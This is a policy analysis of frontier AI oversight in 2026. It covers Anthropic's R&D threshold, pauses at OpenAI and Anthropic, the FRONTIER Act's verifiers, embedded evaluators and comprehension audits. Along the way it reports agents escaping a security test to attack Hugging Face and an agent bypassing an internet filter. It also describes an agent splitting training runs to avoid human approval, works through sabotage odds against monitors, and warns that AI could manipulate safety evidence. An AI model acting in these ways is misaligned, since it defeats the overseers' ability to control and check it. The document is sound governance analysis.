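The strength of the argument against stopping alone depends on the size of the company's lead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a careless rival. It could stop for two months and still be ahead, but if it stopped for six, the rival would end up three months ahead, and the world might well be less safe. The argument therefore supports limiting how long a company stops alone more than it supports giving up the promise altogether.

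The new policy keeps a version of that promise. Anthropic will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it cannot match them. It acknowledges in the policy that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. In the more likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic decides whether to delay.

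The timing is also awkward. Under the old policy, a threshold called AI R&D-4 covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic dropped the threshold two weeks later.

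This is reasonably defensible because Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for its later models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, and the new policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems with extensive access to sensitive work. Still, the current R&D threshold is set at a much higher level of automation. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding measures.

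### One threshold in practice

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling, although Mowshowitz notes that it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97. This is 0.03 short of the threshold of 2, a difference of about 11 days of normal progress in a year. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still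 leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence available in November showed that it had.

Zinner compared successive versions of the filing Anthropic made as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, that it had met the threshold. The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

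Zinner's newsletter lists a bot as co-author, which is a reason for caution, but it quotes the filing directly. The two statements are also compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, and the system card concerned a single model.

Allowing forecasts is sensible because benchmark trends reveal a speed-up only after the research behind it has happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

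On 5 November, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy, ETV Bharat reported. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's news or policy pages a week later, and press coverage up to early December shows no sign of the promised analysis. Securities law made Anthropic careful about what it told investors, and that is so far the main reason the public knows the company crossed its most important research threshold.

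Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy's planned measures at this point include:

- ambitious research projects on defending against the best-equipped attackers;
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems;
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour and of its own methods for auditing them;
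- internal attempts to break its safeguards that work better than the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programme.

Anthropic had finished the last of these promised measures for its biological weapons filters by 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. So at least one measure was ready before the company declared the threshold met. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a filter for questions about weapons does little about agents working inside the company.

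The firmest consequence is an outside review, which Anthropic must obtain whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. But the policy calls a model highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the AI R&D threshold. If Anthropic met the threshold because of models it has yet to build, it could argue that no current model qualifies. The next risk report is due by February 2027, and Anthropic could settle the question by commissioning the review anyway.

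### Configurations and safety cases

The speed of AI progress tends to become clear only late, so a threshold could instead be based on how a developer has arranged its research. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has begun a series on this approach. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, aims to distinguish ordinary AI development from genuinely recursive development and to identify the configurations that need extra protection.

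Two developers could use the same model in different ways. At the first, agents write the code that engineers ask for, and staff start every training run. At the second, agents choose the experiments, start the runs and use the results to train the next model, while people read a weekly summary. Both might progress at the same speed, in which case a threshold based on speed would treat them alike. A threshold based on configuration would require more of the second developer, which would know it had crossed the threshold on the day it adopted the arrangement. But a developer could evade such a threshold by adding a person who approved every step without reading it and calling the result routine.

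In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making frontier training runs conditional on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and other hazardous facilities.

A safety case for using AI agents to train a successor might claim that the agents cannot sabotage it unnoticed. Suppose tests show that monitors catch 90 per cent of harmful code changes. If sabotage needs three separate changes to get through, and the monitors' mistakes are independent, an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of success. If it needs only one change and 1,000 agents each try once, about 100 will succeed. The strength of the safety case therefore depends on its assumptions about how sabotage works as well as on the test result, and a reviewer would have to examine those assumptions.

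A strict safety-case requirement differs from a threshold mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Under a threshold, a developer can continue until someone shows that it has crossed the line, which is why months of argument over whether Anthropic's speed-up was 1.5, 1.97 or 2 had so little effect on its work. With a safety-case requirement, uncertainty would count against the developer, which would have to delay the training run. Because the requirement would apply to training, it would also cover models that a company never intends to release.

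Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. It used to list the controls for each future level of capability, but the company found such lists too rigid and now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. The company acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. It also warns that by the time AI reaches those levels, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the argument and could manipulate the evidence.

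A requirement for safety cases could amount to a ban if reviewers demanded near-certainty, because nobody might be able to provide it. It could also become a formality before a launch if companies approved their own cases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The scaling officer is McCandlish, a co-founder, according to NDTV. The board and a separate trust must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are risky too.

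### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work in 2026, which gives some idea of what voluntary limits can do.

OpenAI's clearest use of a threshold concerned hacking. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber-security, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release. The threshold changed how the company worked, but OpenAI itself decided when the new controls were good enough.

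OpenAI's other pauses followed accidents. In July, its agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards.

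No American state could have ordered any of this, whereas a company can stop a training run the same day. Developers also have information that no regulator has, but they may still be slow to notice a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, and OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic's main pause had no such trigger. In late November it announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security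 work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Anthropic could extend it if the safeguards were not ready in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research can go ahead. If Anthropic finished such a model every two months, its newest model would be unavailable for capabilities research about a quarter of the time, but it could still use older models for that work.

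Critics doubt that the delay is significant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. New Claude models went on sale as usual in September and November. Tech Trenches does accept that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

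Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October and determined that it had met its AI R&D threshold by 10 November, so that determination can't have caused the delay. The best-known pause by a frontier developer came from a decision its policy allowed but did not require. The decision reflects well on Anthropic's management, but it is weak evidence that the policy works as a safeguard, because different managers could carry on under the same policy.

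Competition makes that a real possibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that AI systems that improve AI are the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without them. A company that believes this has a strong incentive to conclude that each threshold is still some way off. Anthropic did eventually reach the inconvenient conclusion, and it had earlier held back Claude Mythos for about four months, which it says lost it much of its lead. Six weeks is also a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

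Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety practices spread between companies. When Anthropic adopts one and recruits mention it to the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". There is some evidence for it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and a White House accord then called for similar steps across the industry. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying near the front, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build powerful systems faster, which is a bad trade if the practices they copy are inadequate.

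Amodei doesn't want to rely on example alone, and in the same essay asks Congress to require risk assessments before training and internal use. Even without a law, it would be easy to add some of what voluntary pauses lack, such as outside verification. Pretraining a frontier model uses an enormous number of chips for weeks, so an outsider with access to a company's computing records could tell whether it had waited until January.

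## Outside assessors, audits and government review

A compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed its own plan, such as whether Anthropic kept to its delay. People also use "audit" for three other kinds of review. An adequacy assessment checks whether the plan is good enough, and a model test measures what a model can do and how it behaves. In embedded evaluation, an evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access and watches development as it happens.

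Outside assessors, auditors and government reviewers differ a lot in what they can reveal about how a developer uses its AI systems internally. Suppose a developer's safety framework says that staff must approve any training run above a certain amount of computing. An agent splits a large experiment into fifty runs, each just under the limit, so no person approves it.

A compliance auditor would find an approval in the logs for every run above the limit and pass the company. An adequacy assessor might notice that the rule applies to each run separately, and recommend a limit on the total. A model tester could put the agent in a simulated research environment to see whether it splits runs. The test could show a tendency to do so, but not what the agent had done at work, and models increasingly recognise tests. An embedded evaluator could spot the fifty runs on the day they happened, if she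 had access to the logs and knew what to look for.

Compliance audits are the easiest of the four to require by law, because the auditor has a written standard to check against. They can catch a developer that secretly ignores its own rules on internal use, but they can't help when the rules are weak.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, sorts developers into three tiers. It would require compliance audits of some developers and add adequacy assessments for the largest. The bill's financial figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

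| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
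| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory with no sales would avoid most of the duties, as it would under the state laws. Safe Superintelligence might be such a company if it trained a large enough model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the company's value at $32 billion.

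Each year, a large developer would hire an outside firm to audit whether it had substantially complied with its framework. This audit would probably miss the fifty small runs. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor would have access to any records, staff or systems it reasonably needed, although the developer could require it to read documents on the premises and forbid it to take notes.

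A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether developers' safety practices are adequate. The bill expressly extends this assessment to internal use, so an IVO could ask how agents start training runs even at a company that hadn't released a model for a year. The IVO would report at least every six months.

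Suppose an IVO noticed the weakness in the rule on training runs. The bill sets out what would happen next:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time, with the changes it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
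4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the developer refused to change the rule, the government would know within a month, but it's less clear what the government could do. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but it doesn't directly require the developer to make the change. A federal official would write the rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory. The separate power to issue emergency orders applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

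Even supporters of the bill see this as a weakness. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO model, wants the government to have more tools for pushing companies to fix problems early. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

The standard an IVO would apply is also hard to use. Under it, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million and the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to choose between those figures,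 so one honest IVO could pass a model that another would fail.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the IVOs. The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, gave the licensing job to the government's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would also have established CAISI in law.

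Before licensing an IVO, the under secretary would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its assessment plan was adequate. The IVO would lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before any IVO had finished an assessment.

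The timetable has a serious gap because the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, and very large developers would have at least a year after the first licence to hire an IVO. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the first licence came a year later, a developer could wait until March 2029 to hire one. The first report might then arrive in September 2029. An under secretary who disliked the system could stop it from starting by not licensing any IVOs.

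### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and its sponsors no longer all backed the same version. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems. No AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

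On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. The revision would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Trahan might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original bill and had not agreed to the changes.

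The new audit requirements could matter a lot for systems that can do research. Under the July text, an IVO looks for catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that faster research is not a catastrophic risk. If the law explicitly covered recursive self-improvement, an IVO could ask directly how much research the agents did and who reviewed it.

Trahan's revision may compete with another bill in the next Congress. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats just elected to their fourth-highest post, is drafting what he calls a strong bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

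### Review by the government itself

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, favours mandatory government review. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one version of it in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would assign the reviews to the Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories that already handle nuclear secrets.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would give the department 90 days to set up a testing programme, some of it classified. The tests would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and check for dangers such as loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior", in which a model secretly works against its developer's aims. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined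 at least $1 million a day.

Unlike an IVO, government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and don't need to keep the developer as a customer. But this bill mainly provides for model tests. An official who tested the agent might never learn about the fifty runs, and a ban on release puts little pressure on a company that wants to use its model internally. A combined system could have the government test models for weapons knowledge, where secrecy matters most, and have IVOs review how the company runs its research.

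Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has supported a more cooperative arrangement. Her Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 would have permanently established in law the federal testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute. The institute would have developed voluntary standards and tests with industry. A voluntary system is much easier to set up and gives companies less reason to hide things from the testers, but it depends on their continued cooperation.

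The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A small government team can therefore do useful work when a company gives it access, but CAISI's tests are voluntary, so the same company could decide not to show it an internal model.

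### California's proposals and the White House accord

Under the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but as an incentive, developers could use a certificate as a defence when sued over an injury or property damage.

Protecting developers from lawsuits over certified models would give them a good reason to invite outside assessors in. But if a certifier missed a flaw and the model hurt someone, the injured person might get nothing from the developer. The protection would also be a weak incentive to certify models used only inside the company, because those models seldom injure people who would sue. The FRONTIER Act doesn't give developers this protection, but it does protect independent verification organizations (IVOs) from most lawsuits.

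California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. At first, people couldn't use the register to tell good auditors from bad ones, but it would make it harder for an auditor with a poor record to start again under a new name. AB 1405 could therefore work alongside either SB 813 or the FRONTIER Act.

The White House accord has the widest support from industry and the least legal force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that leading AI executives signed it with Trump on 29 September, weeks after he called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", but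 nobody can enforce it in court.

An external auditor who reports to a board committee could still be useful, because directors can overrule a chief executive and may be personally embarrassed if they ignore a warning. But the public and the government would depend on the board to pass the warning on. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, so no new federal duty backed up the accord.

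Lau and colleagues say Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order would bind only one company, and a judge, without the staff an agency would have, would have to decide what counted as independent and adequate.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals or a new law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators are meant to have access while decisions are still open. A periodic auditor who learns of a badly supervised training run six months later can only recommend improvements for future runs.

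METR's study of Anthropic, which began a month before the pledge, best shows what such access can produce, even with Anthropic's redactions. But METR's access was temporary, and an embedded evaluator would need to stay on after writing the first report.

How effective the pledges are will depend on their terms. Suppose an evaluator at one of the companies notices the fifty small runs. If she may only tell the company's safety team, the outcome depends on that team. If she may also tell a government office that can intervene, the company has a stronger reason to act. If the company can end her contract the next day, she might hesitate to tell anybody. A developer serious about its pledge could publish the evaluator's contract, including her rights of access, her right to report concerns outside the company, and the grounds for dismissing her.

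Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could request unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. It would have to describe in its report any important limit the developer placed on the IVO's work. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The bill requires "ongoing assessment", which an IVO could carry out partly from its own offices, with reports six months apart. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the bill when it says it would embed outside evaluators in frontier laboratories. The under secretary could require a permanent presence in the rules on minimum standards for assessments.

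### When the company pays its assessor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Fathom expects competition between IVOs to improve their methods. But they would be competing for a handful of customers. An IVO with five clients would lose a fifth of its business if it annoyed one of them and that client switched to a rival.

Europe's system for certifying medical devices shows how outside assessment can go wrong. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. EU law required a private certification body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors found the industrial silicone in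 March 2010.

One of the women with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the European Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The same year, the EU passed new medical device rules that require an unannounced visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years.

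Payment by the company was only one cause of the failure. PIP also deceived TÜV Rheinland, whose checks were too easy to prepare for and concentrated on the company's procedures rather than its products. An AI developer could likewise show an IVO an excellent procedure for approving training runs while its AI agents bypassed that procedure.

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these mistakes. An IVO could demand business records and logs, its report would go straight to the government, and the under secretary could order another assessment to test its findings. The risk of losing its licence would also give an IVO a reason to be strict. But the bill doesn't require surprise checks. A person hurt in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the regulations would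 be safe from such a claim, even if the regulations had let it miss something obvious.

A reasonable argument for the immunity is that a single AI catastrophe could bankrupt any assessor, so the most competent organisations might refuse the work without protection. Congress could keep the protection and weaken the financial tie instead. For example, it could collect a fee from every very large developer and have the under secretary assign the IVOs, so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

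### Too few assessors, and too great an advantage for big companies

Few people know enough about frontier training to judge it, and most of them probably work for frontier developers. Illinois's compulsory audits will need some of the same people from 2028. But the top tier requires few assessors. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord needed a team of ten, that would be 60 people. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract specialised work, such as testing a model's knowledge of biology, to an organisation that already does it.

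Pay is likely to be a bigger obstacle to recruiting assessors than the number of qualified people, since someone who understands a developer's training methods could usually earn much more by joining the developer. A former employee brings useful knowledge but may still own shares in the company or have friends there. The bill requires IVOs to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders, and the annual report on the market would show whether enough candidates remained after these audits.

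The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in a September paper about "regulatory moats", rules that big companies can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, replies that the bill covers only a handful of companies and doesn't apply to start-ups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

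The figures mostly support Franklin. A company at the bottom of the top tier would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, and if ten assessors cost a combined $10 million a year, they would add 0.3 per cent to that. The objection would be more persuasive if big customers began buying only from developers with an IVO, because smaller rivals would then face a cost that the law was not meant to impose on them.

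The centre also objects that industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. That is true of the FRONTIER Act, and it's a good reason to keep the laws on hiring and privacy. But it doesn't justify making every IVO examine hiring tools too, since people who can judge a training run are already scarce.

### Trade secrets

Outside assessors would see some of the most valuable information in the industry. Giving ten more people access adds little risk of a leak when a large developer already employs thousands, but an IVO might serve several competitors and unintentionally pass ideas between them. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers and IVOs to keep unredacted reports for at least five years, and foreign intelligence services would want to steal them.

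The bill lets developers impose confidentiality and security measures on an IVO if the measures are narrowly tailored to protecting secrets. Reports to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Developers would have to give reasons for redacting the public versions, and federal or participating state officials could ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. No such review was available to METR when Anthropic removed its evidence. The bill's review would take up to 30 days, which is slow in an emergency but much better than leaving the decision entirely to the company.

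Those safeguards could not prevent every leak. If a government thought a training method was too dangerous to describe in writing, it could let assessors inspect the method inside the company and record only their conclusion. Checking the assessors' reasoning later would require another visit to the company, so this should be an exception.

### Whether the government could supervise the assessors

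Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, supports private verification partly because AI specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Department of Commerce. The department could set the licensing criteria and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. This would need fewer officials than having the government assess every developer itself.

But the department would still need some very good assessors. The under secretary has to decide whether every part of an IVO's plan is adequate, which is hard for anyone who couldn't carry out much of the plan themselves. CAISI's whole annual budget would pay for only about ten assessors at the cost assumed above. The bill would charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of the register, so Congress would have to find other money for supervising IVOs.

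In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which specialises in auditing AI, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted some auditing provisions clarified. Clarifying funding would also be sensible.

Political independence may be harder to secure than funding. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the bill mentions no Senate vote. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had influenced his decisions on chip exports. Whatever that investigation finds, a department that promotes American industry will face pressure to be lenient with some of the country's most valuable companies.

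Private IVOs provide some protection, because their reports would exist even if the secretary preferred not to hear about a problem. Participating state attorneys general would also get the reports, and could sue a developer that refused an IVO access or failed to respond to its findings. If the developer gave access, answered on time and declined to change its rule on training runs, the attorneys general might have no grounds to sue. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, made the general point in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools.

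## Decisions reserved for people, and powers to shut systems down

Outside assessors can report that a developer's rule on training runs is too weak, but someone with authority has to act on the report. That could be a person inside the company who must approve the next step, or a government official who can order the company to stop. A company can lose its internal control without deciding to, if its staff approve work they no longer understand. Government officials in the United States have almost no such power, and none of the three state laws on frontier developers lets an official halt a dangerous project.

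### Which decisions to reserve

A reserved decision is a consequential one that a person must make and may not delegate to an AI system. The broadest proposal is a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It would require people to approve and take part in any step by which an AI system copies or improves itself (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

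Following this literally at a company where AI systems write most of the code would require people to approve almost everything. If agents ran 1,000 experiments a day, one person approving them all in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each. It makes more sense to reserve for people a few decisions that are hard to undo.

Starting a large training run is the most obvious decision to reserve for people, because it is expensive, fairly rare and produces the model that the next generation of agents will run on. Bodkin and colleagues also list internal use of a new model among the main points for approval. The National Law Review suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor.

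Decisions that weaken oversight are easier to overlook. Switching off a monitor, or letting agents do more without asking, might take one line of code and almost no computing power. A rule about large training runs would miss such a change, even though it could affect every later run. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would count an AI system's unauthorised change to safety restrictions as a loss of control.

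A written rule won't achieve much if the agents can start a large run themselves. A company could keep the necessary credentials from the agents, so that a person has to enter them to start the run. But that person might still approve whatever the agents propose, as people did 86 per cent of the time in the trial where an agent secretly favoured one option.

### More work than anyone can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much output people would have to supervise if AI systems did the research. A company running 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would generate about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would read 600 million words a week, or a little under 100 million a day. The agents would therefore write roughly 10,000 times as much as these people could read.

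Lermen expects the gap to widen. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of agents grew at the same rate, after four years they would write about a million times as much as the thousand people could read.

The starting figure is probably too high for current systems. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem averaged about 41 tokens a second each. Even at that rate, a thousand readers would face 300 to 400 times as much text as they could read, so Lermen's basic conclusion still holds.

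It is less clear that anyone needs to read it all. A research manager supervises staff by looking at their results, asking questions and checking whatever seems odd, without reading every note they make. With AI agents, though, another AI system would probably have to summarise the work first, and the manager would rely on it to include what matters. Lermen points out that building an overseer people can trust this much is an unsolved problem in AI safety.

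People also tend to check less once an automated process has worked well a few times. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of this in public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Where they detected no AI use, another person still reviewed about 80 per cent of code changes, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line of code. For changes made with AI, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its earlier level.

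Some of the decline may be harmless, because routine code needs fewer comments, and frontier developers may review their private code more closely. But Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A record that a person approved each change would not show how closely they had read the code.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a comprehension audit, similar to an oral exam, to test whether the people who approve research understand it. Auditors working inside the company choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study the code, the experiments and the records of past decisions. They then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.

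The team can use AI tools to find and display its work, but not to answer the questions. Its members have to explain how the design works, why they chose it, what the experiments found and how it can fail. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does internally, which no one in the industry can do reliably. The auditors try to establish what the team understood when it approved the work, so anything members learned the night before the audit should not count.

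A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes a smaller gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause the work and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands what it built. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a bad grade, partly because people who feared punishment would have more reason to bluff.

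Apollo Research suggests planting flaws, which measures how many of them reviewers miss. A comprehension audit would instead show whether reviewers know enough to recognise a flaw.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they would take a random sample. If staff didn't understand a quarter of the company's research, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one example. If staff didn't understand 5 per cent, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

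These figures suggest that the audits would be much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at detecting a single dangerous project. If a company completed 1,000 pieces of research in a quarter and one contained sabotage, 17 random audits would have less than a 2 per cent chance of selecting it. Auditors could improve the odds by choosing important or suspicious work, but they would need some idea of which work to examine.

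The meetings would take little time, about 130 working hours a quarter if five people attended each of the 17. The larger burden is that people would have to keep up with the agents. If agents produced ten times as much research as the staff could follow, the company would have to slow the agents down, hire more people or fail its audits. Research could then go only as fast as people can learn, which is both the purpose of the proposal and the main objection to it.

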